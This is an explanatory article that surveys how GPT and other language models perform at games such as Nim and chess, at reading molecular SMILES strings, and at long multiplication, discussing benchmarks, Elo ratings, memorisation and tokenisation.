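In Nim, players take turns removing stones from one of several piles, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. A short calculation gives the right move. The player to move is losing if, with the pile sizes written in binary, every column has an even number of 1s, except near the end when every remaining pile has just one stone. The test began with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

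```
1   0 0 1
3   0 1 1
5   1 0 1
7   1 1 1
    2 2 4
```

Every column in the Nim starting position has an even count, so the player who starts loses to perfect play. Each frontier model won all 50 games in which it moved second, the most any player could win. Rada and Lisý suggest that applying a formula is easier for these models than reasoning about threats on a board. Their results fit that explanation, although Nim's rule is also widely published.

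Connect Four has no such shortcut. The strong opponent used Monte Carlo tree search, which tests a candidate move by playing out many games from it with random moves and counting the wins. It ran 5,000 of these trials before each move, giving more of them to the candidates that had done best so far.

All three models lost every game to this program. Each played only ten games, so a model with a 25% chance of winning each game could still have lost them all, though that would be unlikely. The wins over the random player are less informative. Stacking a single column won about 80% of games on ChildPlay's board, and a player with that win rate would win ten in a row one time in ten.

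Rada and Lisý conclude that the models collapse in the opening, since perfect play lasts until the 41st disc. But that figure counts both players' discs, and the board was about half full by the time GPT-5.4 had made eleven moves, so only GLM-5.2's defeats clearly came early. The study had no human players, so it does not show how hard the program is for a person to beat.

Rada and Lisý then checked whether the models were relying on familiar boards. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game in which players take turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are equivalent because the winning sets of three numbers are the lines of a 3×3 magic square.

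```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. GPT-5.4 chose a best move every time in the number game, 99.5% of the time when the researchers added five to each number, and 99.1% when they retold the game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps, so it was not depending on the look of the board. But noughts and crosses came up in 44 to 71% of the summaries of its reasoning, depending on the disguise, so it could often translate the problem into the familiar game and use what it knew about it. Translating took extra work, with GPT-5.4 writing about 3,600 tokens per move in the story, compared with 800 in the ordinary game.

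Reasoning effort made a large difference in the smaller models. GPT-5 mini chose a best move at noughts and crosses 76% of the time at low effort and 92% at high effort, which used five times as many tokens. ChildPlay's results are therefore a poor guide to how well later versions can play the same game.

### How chess ratings work

Chess provides a finer scale, because testers can measure a model against opponents of known strength. An Elo rating is a number that predicts results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated R should average the following score against an opponent rated S:

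1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

A player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 76% with a lead of 200 rating points and 91% with a lead of 400. In ordinary competition, a player's rating changes after each game by K times the difference between the actual and expected scores, where K is a constant that the organiser chooses. If K is 20, a player with an expected score of 76% who loses drops about 15 points.

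Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) used the same formula differently in *LLM CHESS*. They kept a chess engine's rating fixed and found the model rating at which the expected score matched the actual score. For example, a model that scored 25% against an engine rated 750 would be rated about 560.

A rating is meaningful only relative to the other players in the pool. The notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues Kolasani and colleagues' work, warn against comparing ratings from the website chess.com with those of FIDE, the international chess federation. Elo also assumes that a single number captures a player's strength. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran tournaments between 20 models and counted loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They found about 79 in noughts and crosses but only eight in chess, so a single ranking suits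 chess better than noughts and crosses.

### The chess player of 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text rather than holding a conversation. It can supply the next move when given a bare record of a chess game, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." Slatton (2023) put its strength at around 1800 Elo. It beat the engine Stockfish at a level equivalent to 1700, lost respectably at 2000 and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton had earlier tried the chat version of GPT-4, which lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, despite using descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning.

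The result was surprising because machine-learning models had until then needed a design made for games and training by self-play to be good at chess, as Carlini explained in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). It also broke the usual pattern of newer versions performing better. When the blogger Dynomight set 13 models against Stockfish on its lowest setting in November 2024, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still far ahead of the others, including newer ones. A forum post about that test, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, lists four possible explanations: instruction training destroys a skill that large untuned models have, this model was trained on more chess, its architecture differs, or different kinds of training data compete.

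There is good evidence that training data affects how well models play chess. Willison (2024) cited an OpenAI statement that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. He said that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess at that time. But training data cannot fully explain chess ability, since GPT-4's chat version played badly despite being trained on these games.

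Slatton blamed the chat models' training with human feedback. The gap between the two GPT-3.5 models fits this explanation, but Carlini describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as instruction-tuned, so training a model to follow instructions cannot by itself destroy the skill.

Prompt format explains part of the rest. In follow-up experiments that Willison describes, three solved examples greatly improved the model's play, and so did making it repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. Repeating the moves has the model continue a game record again. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* similarly rated the chat model at around 1000 when correctly prompted, despite its reputation for illegal moves. These gains came without retraining, so the chat models must have kept some skill that the usual prompts didn't bring out. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models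 learned chess by continuing game records, and that chat training and chat prompts both took them away from that format.

Tests on single positions showed a different pattern. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4 solved 19.5% of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo 22.9% and GPT-4o 50.1%. The share of illegal answers fell from 18.3% to 16.3% and then 12.7%. This improvement did not carry over to whole games. Kolasani and colleagues had GPT-4o play 30 games against a random player, and it won one, lost two and drew 27. It could request a list of legal moves at any time, and it followed the instructions without fault, but it usually failed to checkmate, and its games lasted almost to the 100-move limit.

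### Reasoning models at chess

Models trained to reason did much better. At medium effort, o3 won all 30 of its games against the same random player. Across the models that Kolasani and colleagues tested, those with reasoning won 45% of games on average and those without won 0.7%. GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31% of its moves and o4-mini, at medium effort, on 4%, counting as a blunder any move that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Against a chess engine, though, o3 at low effort earned a rating of only about 758 on the chess.com scale, slightly above the average player there.

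In August 2025, o3 won an exhibition chess tournament between language models. Chessdom reported that the models played without tools or any check on whether their moves were legal. A month later, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, as it stood in November 2026, covers the longest run of GPT versions. It rates models on the scale of the chess website Lichess, based on their games against each other and against engines with known ratings. A player that moves at random has a fixed rating of 400, the lowest on Lichess, but models can fall below it because they can lose games by making illegal moves. A model gets one retry after an illegal move and forfeits if it makes another. The last column gives the share of moves that were illegal at the first attempt.

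| Version and effort | Rating | 95% range | Games | Illegal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 52.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 16.5 |
| o1 | 148 | 33 to 262 | 83 | 7.1 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 | 688 to 1482 | 22 | 0.0 |
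| GPT-5.1, high | 1430 | 1277 to 1582 | 39 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 62 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 1740 | 1471 to 2008 | 9 | 0.5 |

OpenAI took three years to release a model that clearly beats gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on this scale. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first whose rating range lies entirely above the older model's. The leaderboard converts its rating to about 1763 on the FIDE scale, the level of a solid club player. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is rated higher, at 2243, though that rating is based on 13 games. Among models that do not reason before moving, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still ranks first.

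Ratings rise unevenly from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, and some of the unevenness is noise. The ranges for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 overlap, so their order could easily change with more games. For several of these models, reasoning effort affects the rating more than version does. GPT-5 is rated 1085 at medium effort and 201 at minimal, and GPT-5.1 drops from 1430 to 487 with reasoning off.

The drop at GPT-5.5 is too large to be noise within this test. GPT-5.5 rates no higher than 523 at any effort level, close to a random player, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol both exceed 1100. But in *ChessBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude summarised figures from another benchmark that rate GPT-5.5 at 1119 and GPT-5.4 at 1029. If both sets of figures are right, something about the first harness probably suits GPT-5.5 badly, and the model may not have lost any chess ability. The two scales also differ widely, with Gemini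 3.1 Pro rated 1149 on one and over 2000 on the other.

Illegal moves are now rare for the reasoning models, but they still occur. If GPT-6 Astra makes an illegal first attempt on 0.5% of its moves, and its errors are independent, about one in five 40-move games will contain an illegal attempt. Rates are far higher when the model cannot reason at length or the position is unusual. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models at their lowest reasoning settings and found illegal moves in 74.7% of positions for GPT-3.5, 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5. On the positions unlike those of normal play, all three models failed at least 70% of the time.

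Contamination is harder to rule out in chess than in invented games, because the web holds millions of recorded games and OpenAI trained on some of them. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reduces the risk by using 100 positions from simulated games that begin with six random moves by each side. Each position has one best move, and Epoch AI excluded positions where that move is an obvious capture. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced players each tried about 20 puzzles and solved between 40% and 75% of them.

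## Molecules written as text

A language model receives a molecule, like a chess position, as a line of symbols, and has to work out which parts are next to each other. In ChildPlay's Guess-the-SMILES task, the models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o almost always failed to turn a drawn molecule into its SMILES string. One interpretation is that the models' apparent skill at chemistry reflects overfitting, meaning they had learned familiar examples but not how to handle new ones. Most later tests give the model the string instead of a drawing.

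### From a ring to a string

Chemists treat a molecule as a graph, in which the points are atoms and the lines joining them are bonds. A SMILES string records a walk through that graph. For example, CC1CCC(=O)C1 is one SMILES string for 3-methylcyclopentanone, a ring of five carbon atoms with an oxygen atom attached to one of them and a sixth carbon attached to another.

```
symbol   C   C1  C   C   C   (=O)  C1
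atom     1   2   3   4   5    6    7
```

Each letter is an atom, and neighbouring atoms in the string usually share a bond. The brackets mark a branch, so atom 7 bonds to atom 5 rather than to the oxygen. The equals sign marks the oxygen's double bond. Writing a ring as a line of text means cutting one of its bonds, and the two 1s mark the atoms on either side of the cut, here atoms 2 and 7. The string omits hydrogen atoms because a reader can infer them from the bonds each carbon has left to form.

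Suppose someone asks how many bonds separate the first carbon from the oxygen. Following the string gives the path 1–2–3–4–5–6, which has five bonds, but the ring closure allows a shorter path, 1–2–7–5–6, with four. Atoms 2 and 7 are bonded to each other but far apart in the string, so the reader has to rebuild the graph, in effect listing its seven bonds, before searching it.

The walk can also start at a different atom. O=C1CCC(C)C1 is the same molecule written from the oxygen. Its first six atoms are the first six of the first string in reverse order, and the seventh atom is the same in both. Chemistry software can apply fixed rules to choose one string per molecule, called the canonical SMILES, or it can randomise the walk. A model that reliably rebuilds the graph should do about equally well with either kind of string.

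### ChemIQ

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested this with ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 questions in eight categories. A program generates the questions and computes most of the answers, mainly using molecules from ZINC, a database of drug-like compounds. For shortest-path questions, it attaches marker atoms at two random positions in a molecule and counts the bonds between them, keeping three molecules for every distance from 3 to 20 bonds. For atom mapping, it writes a molecule as two different strings, and the model has to match each atom in one string to the same atom in the other. The program uses only molecules without symmetry for this task, so each question has one right answer.

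In two categories, the model has to count a molecule's carbon atoms or rings. In another, it has to give the molecule's systematic name, and any name that a naming program converts back to the right structure counts as correct. The reaction questions require it to predict the product of one of nine undergraduate-level reactions. In the NMR questions, it has to work out a structure from simulated spectra that give clues to each atom's surroundings. The last category is a puzzle in which each halogen (fluorine, chlorine or bromine) is worth a hidden number of points at each position on a fixed framework, and the model has to predict one molecule's total from the totals of seven others.

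The table gives scores in percent, with o3-mini at its three effort levels. The models had no tools.

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting carbon atoms | 4 | 4 | 70 | 80 | 92 |
| Counting rings | 17 | 46 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Shortest path, canonical | 6 | 11 | 41 | 70 | 89 |
| Shortest path, randomised | 6 | 6 | 24 | 37 | 56 |
| Atom mapping, randomised | 0 | 0 | 5 | 27 | 50 |
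| Naming, canonical | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 29 |
| Naming, randomised | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| Halogen puzzle, exact totals | about 0 | 0 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Reactions, canonical | 0 | 18 | 36 | 51 | 56 |
| NMR, small molecules | 0 | 20 | 35 | 65 | 74 |
| NMR, larger molecules | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All 816 questions | – | 7 | 27 | 43 | 57 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance at counting carbon atoms or finding paths in randomised strings. The prompts asked for an answer without comments, and GPT-4o answered these questions in about two tokens, which left it no room to work through the problem. Runcie and colleagues did not test it with prompts to reason step by step. The jump from 7% to 57% therefore reflects both the effect of step-by-step working and that of o3-mini's training. The improvement within o3-mini is easier to interpret because only the effort setting changed. The model wrote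 about 1,600 tokens per question at low effort and 19,000 at high effort.

### Which questions need the graph

A model can count a molecule's rings without working out the molecular graph. The text marks each ring closure with a pair of digits, so the model can count the digits and halve the total. A summary of o3-mini's reasoning on one question describes focusing on these digits. GPT-4o's score of 46% on this task is therefore weak evidence that it could read a molecule.

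Atom mapping does need the graph. A random pairing of the seven atoms in the example above has a 1 in 5,040 chance of being right, and a memorised name would not help, because the answer depends on how the program happened to write the two strings. At high effort, o3-mini mapped molecules of up to 24 atoms.

Finding the shortest path also generally requires the graph, but the canonical strings in this task always begin at one of the marker atoms, so the position of the other is a good clue to the distance. When the strings were randomised, which removes this clue, o3-mini's score at high effort fell from 89% to 56%. Runcie and colleagues take such drops as a sign that the models may rely on heuristics instead of parsing the whole graph. That is plausible, but the drop is weak evidence about whether the models had memorised particular strings.

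Memorisation could help most with naming molecules, since databases list names and strings side by side. Simple lookup does not fit the results well, though, because o3-mini named almost as many drug-like molecules from randomised strings as from canonical ones. But on a harder set of 30 molecules, each with six chemical groups attached to a benzene ring, o3-mini at high effort named 83% from canonical strings and only 30% from randomised ones. These figures are rough because the set is small, but the gap is too large to ignore.

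Recall might also have helped with the small NMR problems. Their molecules have at most ten non-hydrogen atoms, and the prompt gives the molecular formula, which could be enough to make a well-known compound the model's first guess.

### GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5 scored 70.2% on ChemIQ without tools, according to BLOPIG's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a post by one of the benchmark's creators. The model made one mistake in 108 shortest-path questions, half of which used randomised strings, and was almost perfect at both counting tasks and the halogen puzzle. But it solved only three of the 50 larger NMR problems, the same number as o3-mini, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten. ChemIQ has no human scores, but on SUPERChem, a broader chemistry test, Peking University reports that GPT-5 at high effort scored 38.5% and second-year chemistry students scored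 40.3%.

The strongest evidence against memorisation comes from molecules added to the public database PubChem between October and December 2025, after GPT-5's release. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 could find the shortest path between two halogen atoms in each of 2,919 such molecules. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 answered 92.2% correctly from SMILES. Some of the molecules may have appeared elsewhere earlier, but GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorised the number of bonds between two particular atoms in thousands of them.

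The same study shows that GPT-5 performs better when it does not have to rebuild the graph. When the researchers replaced the string with MolJSON, their own format, which lists every atom and bond, its accuracy rose to 98.5% and it used a little over half as many tokens. *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in models from Google and DeepSeek. Their accuracy with SMILES fell from 42% on moderately common molecules to 20% on rare ones, but stayed between about 76% and 80% with an explicit graph. These models could evidently handle unfamiliar molecules, but often failed to work out their structure from the string.

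*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) paired most of its counting questions with one that asks which atoms the model is counting. The best of 38 open-weight models was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at high effort, which scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on identifying the atoms, so most of its correct counts probably came from finding the right atoms. But all of the top ten models did worse when the researchers rewrote the strings, for example by randomising them. Effort mattered here too, with GPT-OSS 120B scoring 47.5% overall at high effort and 26.5% at medium. ml-jku's *ChemSets Leaderboard* shows a similar gap for the model on ChemIQ, 65.6% against 36.9%.

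Newer GPT models may be less affected by randomised strings. In one comparison in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored 91.6% with canonical strings and 92.8% with randomised ones, a difference within the margin of error. It scored 28.8% with DeepSMILES, a less common notation that marks branches and rings differently. The model could apparently handle atoms listed in a different order but still depended heavily on a familiar notation.

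### Writing molecules and predicting their behaviour

A model may read a molecular notation well but write it poorly. In a 2026 study by Runcie and colleagues, GPT-5 converted SMILES to MolJSON correctly 92.3% of the time, but MolJSON to SMILES only 48.3% of the time. When asked to invent molecules that met a list of conditions, such as ring sizes and distances between halogens, it succeeded in 95.3% of cases when it answered in MolJSON and 64.0% when it answered in SMILES.

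Accuracy on Guess-the-SMILES depended on the final string. If GPT-5 often miswrote molecules when given a complete list of their atoms and bonds, some of the failures from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o may have come from writing the string rather than reading the drawing.

Predicting what a molecule does is a separate skill from working out its string. In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a molecule related to each target and described the change that would turn it into the target, without revealing the target's name or string. GPT-5.5 wrote the correct string in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the set. But even when given the target's string, it was right only 51.5% of the time about whether the molecule blocks BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, and 34.3% of the time about whether it is active against HIV. Random guessing would score 50% on either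 question. The test is harder than an ordinary sample because half of its pairs consist of related molecules with opposite activity.

GPT-5.5 also relied on a related molecule's properties when given them. In a test of smells, the researchers changed only a molecule's handedness, the arrangement of its atoms in space, and told the model what the original smelled of. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions scored 0.994 when the two molecules had smells in common and 0.061 when they did not. Copying the original's description would have produced about the same scores.

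GPT models have made progress on some physical properties. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026) tested them on energy rankings for 27 molecules and compared them with a force field, a set of formulas for estimating a molecule's energy. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order. GPT-5 beat the force field by 0.07 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.17 and GPT-6 Astra by 0.44, but only Astra's lead was statistically clear. The median lead hardly changed, at 0.40, 0.39 and 0.45, so the newer models seem to have improved mainly on molecules where GPT-5 did badly.

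### Is the skill overfitting?

GPT-4o's results on ChemIQ are consistent with overfitting but do not prove it, since a model that must answer immediately could also fail because it cannot work through the problem first. Overfitting no longer fits GPT-5's reading of molecular structure, because the model succeeds on new compounds and on strings written in arbitrary order. It remains a plausible explanation for predictions of biological activity and smell, where GPT-5.5 could construct the right molecule and still predict no better than chance, or repeat what it had learned about a similar molecule.

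None of this shows how newer models would do on ChildPlay's own task, because SMILES questions leave out the drawing and nobody appears to have published a rerun of Guess-the-SMILES on any model later than GPT-4o.

The closest recent test, *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), gave models 300 chemical drawings as ordinary images rather than text and asked for the position of every atom in space. GPT-6 Astra built 85.0% of the molecules correctly, GPT-6.1 Sol 80.7% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 26.3%. The models could run code and use chemistry software, so the scores do not measure what they could do unaided.

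In one of its failures, GPT-6.1 Sol built the wrong molecule from a drawing of malayamycin A, a natural product. The drawing specifies the handedness of six atoms. The model's script captured four but missed the thick bonds that determine the other two. It then tried the four possible arrangements of those two atoms and kept the one with the lowest energy, which had one atom the wrong way round. GPT-6 Astra got all six right from the same drawing.

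## Multiplying and forecasting numbers

A model that answers a question about a molecule may already know something about the compound, but such knowledge is much less help in multiplication. Apart from the times table and a method for combining its entries, no prior knowledge is useful for working out 4,831 × 7,296. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so most of these multiplications have probably never appeared in any training data. Prior knowledge is also of little help in continuing a bare series of numbers, unless the model recognises the series.

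### One product, column by column

Long multiplication finds 127 × 82 by multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other, adding the products in each column and carrying the excess to the left.

| Column | Products | Carried in | Total | Digit written | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 2×2 + 7×8 = 60 | 1 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1×2 + 2×8 = 18 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
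| Thousands | 1×8 = 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 10,414. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on for one factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. For column k,

s_k = the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k

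digit k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10, rounded down

Here r is the carry, and "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. Because of the carries, each digit of the answer can depend on every product in its own column and in all the columns to its right. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81.

GPT-5.2 gets 127 × 82 wrong. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told the model to answer with only the integer and tried every pair of numbers in order of size. It got every product right up to 126 × 126, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82. Carrying 5 instead of 6 out of the tens column would produce that answer, but the output alone does not show whether the model did this.

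A model that answers immediately also has to write the leading 1 before any of the carries that produce it, because it writes from left to right. It avoids this problem if it writes out the columns first.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and matching fragments

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random examples of each type of arithmetic problem, with solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and roughly a tenth of five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right.

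To check for memorisation, OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered two ways of writing each problem, so it could have missed problems written differently. GPT-3's wrong answers also suggested that it was calculating, because it often failed to carry a 1, an unlikely mistake if it were reproducing memorised answers.

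In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked later versions to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers without giving them solved examples. GPT-3.5 got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on longer numbers. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on numbers of the sizes used in training but failed on larger ones. Neither training on the written steps nor a $50,000 run that continued long after the model had learned the training sizes fixed this.

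Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of computations they have seen, without learning the general method. A fragment is an intermediate result together with all the steps that lead to it. When the model answered a test problem correctly, the fragments in its working had appeared more often in the training data. A model can also get some digits right without doing the full multiplication. For example, the last digit of 127 × 82 depends only on the 7 and the 2, and the size of the answer depends mostly on the leading digits. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error, so the model had probably recalled those answers or found them some other way.

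Familiar fragments are correlated with correct answers, but this may be because the most common fragments are the easiest. The correlation may also weaken in larger models. Sato compared the accuracy of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with frequencies in a large collection of web text. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, which he takes as a sign that the models shift from memorising to calculating as they get larger.

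Dziri and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, it completes n steps without error with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1% and only the single-digit products count as steps, the model completes 85% of four-digit problems without error, 44% of nine-digit problems and 2% of twenty-digit problems.

The argument is sound, but it weakens the case for fragment matching. A person who knew long multiplication perfectly but slipped once in a hundred steps would also do worse on longer numbers, so a model's falling accuracy does not show that it lacks the method. Errors in the working are more informative. In a 2023 blog post, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, GPT-4 split the product of two four-digit numbers into the right 16 parts but failed to add them up. Testing a model in an unusual number system,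 such as base 9, is another way to tell whether it has learned a method or relies on familiar examples.

### Can the network learn the method at all?

Dziri and colleagues suspected that transformers might be inherently limited at tasks like this. Bai and colleagues have since shown that a tiny transformer can multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on only problems and answers, their two-layer network got fewer than 1% right, and a twelve-layer one did no better. The small network reached 100% after they trained it on examples with the working written out and removed a little more of the working at each stage, until only the answer was left.

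The network was large enough to do the calculation, but did not learn it through ordinary training. It learned the first and last few digits of the answer but failed to learn the middle ones, which depend on the most products of digits.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes models' difficulty with multiplication to the way numbers are written. In a single line of text, digits that must be combined end up far apart. When the digit products are laid out on a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The point about encoding is fair, but a network designed around long multiplication is weak evidence of what a general language model will learn from text.

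Reinforcement learning may be more relevant to GPT models. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) first trained small models on multiplication problems, only 10% or 25% of which included written working. The models got almost nothing right until reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%, presumably because it rewarded correct answers, which usually came from attempts with working. OpenAI's reasoning training may have had a similar effect on a much larger scale.

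### From four digits to nine

The computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1 managed numbers of up to nine digits. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. An informal web page, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), has tracked results on seven multiplication problems of increasing length. The table combines these results with the earlier ones. The tests use different prompts and numbers, so only large differences in the results mean much.

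| Version | Numbers multiplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 × 2 digits | 29.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 × 3 digits | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 3 × 3 digits | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 4 digits | Struggled |
| o1 | More than 9 digits | Struggled |
| o3-mini, high effort | 7 × 7 digits | Right on the one product tried |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Up to 15 significant digits | 14.2% |
| GPT-5, maximum reasoning | Up to 15 significant digits | 97.8% |
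| GPT-5.2, integer only | Every pair up to 126 | All correct |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 × 9 digits | 5 out of 5 |

The two GPT-5 rows are the most useful because they come from one model and one test. Nearly all of GPT-5's skill at long multiplication depends on written reasoning, which takes a lot of computation. Kreitner and colleagues found that reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Models did very well at addition, however, with or without reasoning.

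Sato's result for GPT-5.2 is instead the largest size up to which the model makes no mistakes. A single error ends the run, so a model can score low and still be highly accurate. The largest Qwen2.5 model made its first mistake just above 42, yet got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right. GPT-5.2 may therefore get most three-digit products right despite failing at 127. Still, the failure shows that it has no completely reliable method, even though it can multiply thousands of pairs correctly.

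According to *LLM Mental Math*, no model solved the nine-digit product in May 2025, while GPT-5.5 got all 35 answers right in June 2026. The 2025 result is doubtful because JavaScript was later found to have rounded the expected answer, so the test may have marked correct answers wrong, and the older models were not retested. The hardest product, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is also more likely than most to appear on the web. GPT-5.5's perfect score fits the upward trend, but random numbers would have been a better test.

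Deng argues that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones, so a model that can do the first but not the second has failed to grasp the principle. This argument is persuasive for GPT-4o, which failed at sizes where a careful student would succeed, but less so for o1, because few people would get a ten-digit product right without checking their work.

### How digits become tokens

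Some arithmetic errors originate in the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before the model does any calculation. GPT-3's tokeniser had a vocabulary built from the most common character sequences in its data, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not, and 42235630 was split into 422, 35 and 630. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI switched to splitting numbers into chunks of three digits, starting from the left.

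Singh and Strouse (2024) showed in *Tokenization counts* that the direction in which a tokenizer splits numbers into chunks affects addition. Putting commas in the numbers makes the chunks start from the right instead of the left.

```
no commas     830 208 0   +  352 945 6   =  118 315 36
with commas   8 302 080   +  3 529 456   =  11 831 536
```

In the first line, the last chunk of the answer covers two columns, while the last chunks of the numbers being added cover one. With commas, the chunks line up. On numbers of seven to nine digits, commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 8% right when the answer was longer than both numbers. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, but not when Singh and Strouse placed them every three digits from the left, so the improvement came from aligning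 the chunks rather than from the extra tokens.

GPT-5 still splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked it and other models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Most of its errors came from misaligning the digits of the two numbers, and when GPT-4o misaligned them, it was typically by exactly three places.

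Splitting numbers into single digits is no cure, however. Google's models appear to do this, and they misaligned numbers more often overall.

Many of the remaining errors were wrong carries in columns that added up to 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for carrying. In several models these errors occurred almost independently, as the (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation assumes. This pattern looks more like occasional mistakes in applying a method than gaps in memorised answers.

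### Easy sums in long problems

Writing out the steps does not guarantee a correct answer when the model also has to decide what to calculate. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated word problems about the numbers of classrooms, bags and stationery in schools. Each sentence defined one quantity in terms of others, the sentences came in random order, and some quantities were irrelevant to the question. To keep the arithmetic trivial, all numbers were remainders after division by 5, so every answer was from 0 to 4. The prompt included five example problems with step-by-step solutions.

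GPT-4 Turbo was close to guessing on problems that needed nine or more operations, and GPT-4o on those that needed eleven or more. Always answering 0 would have scored about 32%. There were only 30 problems of each length, too few to rule out a little remaining skill, but accuracy clearly fell as problems got longer. In the failures that Ye and colleagues show, the models calculated quantities they did not need or tried to use ones they had not yet worked out.

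The same study provides evidence against an inherent limit. A small GPT-2-style model trained only on such problems reached 99% accuracy and also solved some that needed more steps than any in its training. The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because the small model had far more relevant training, but its success shows that a model can learn a procedure by predicting text and apply it to longer problems.

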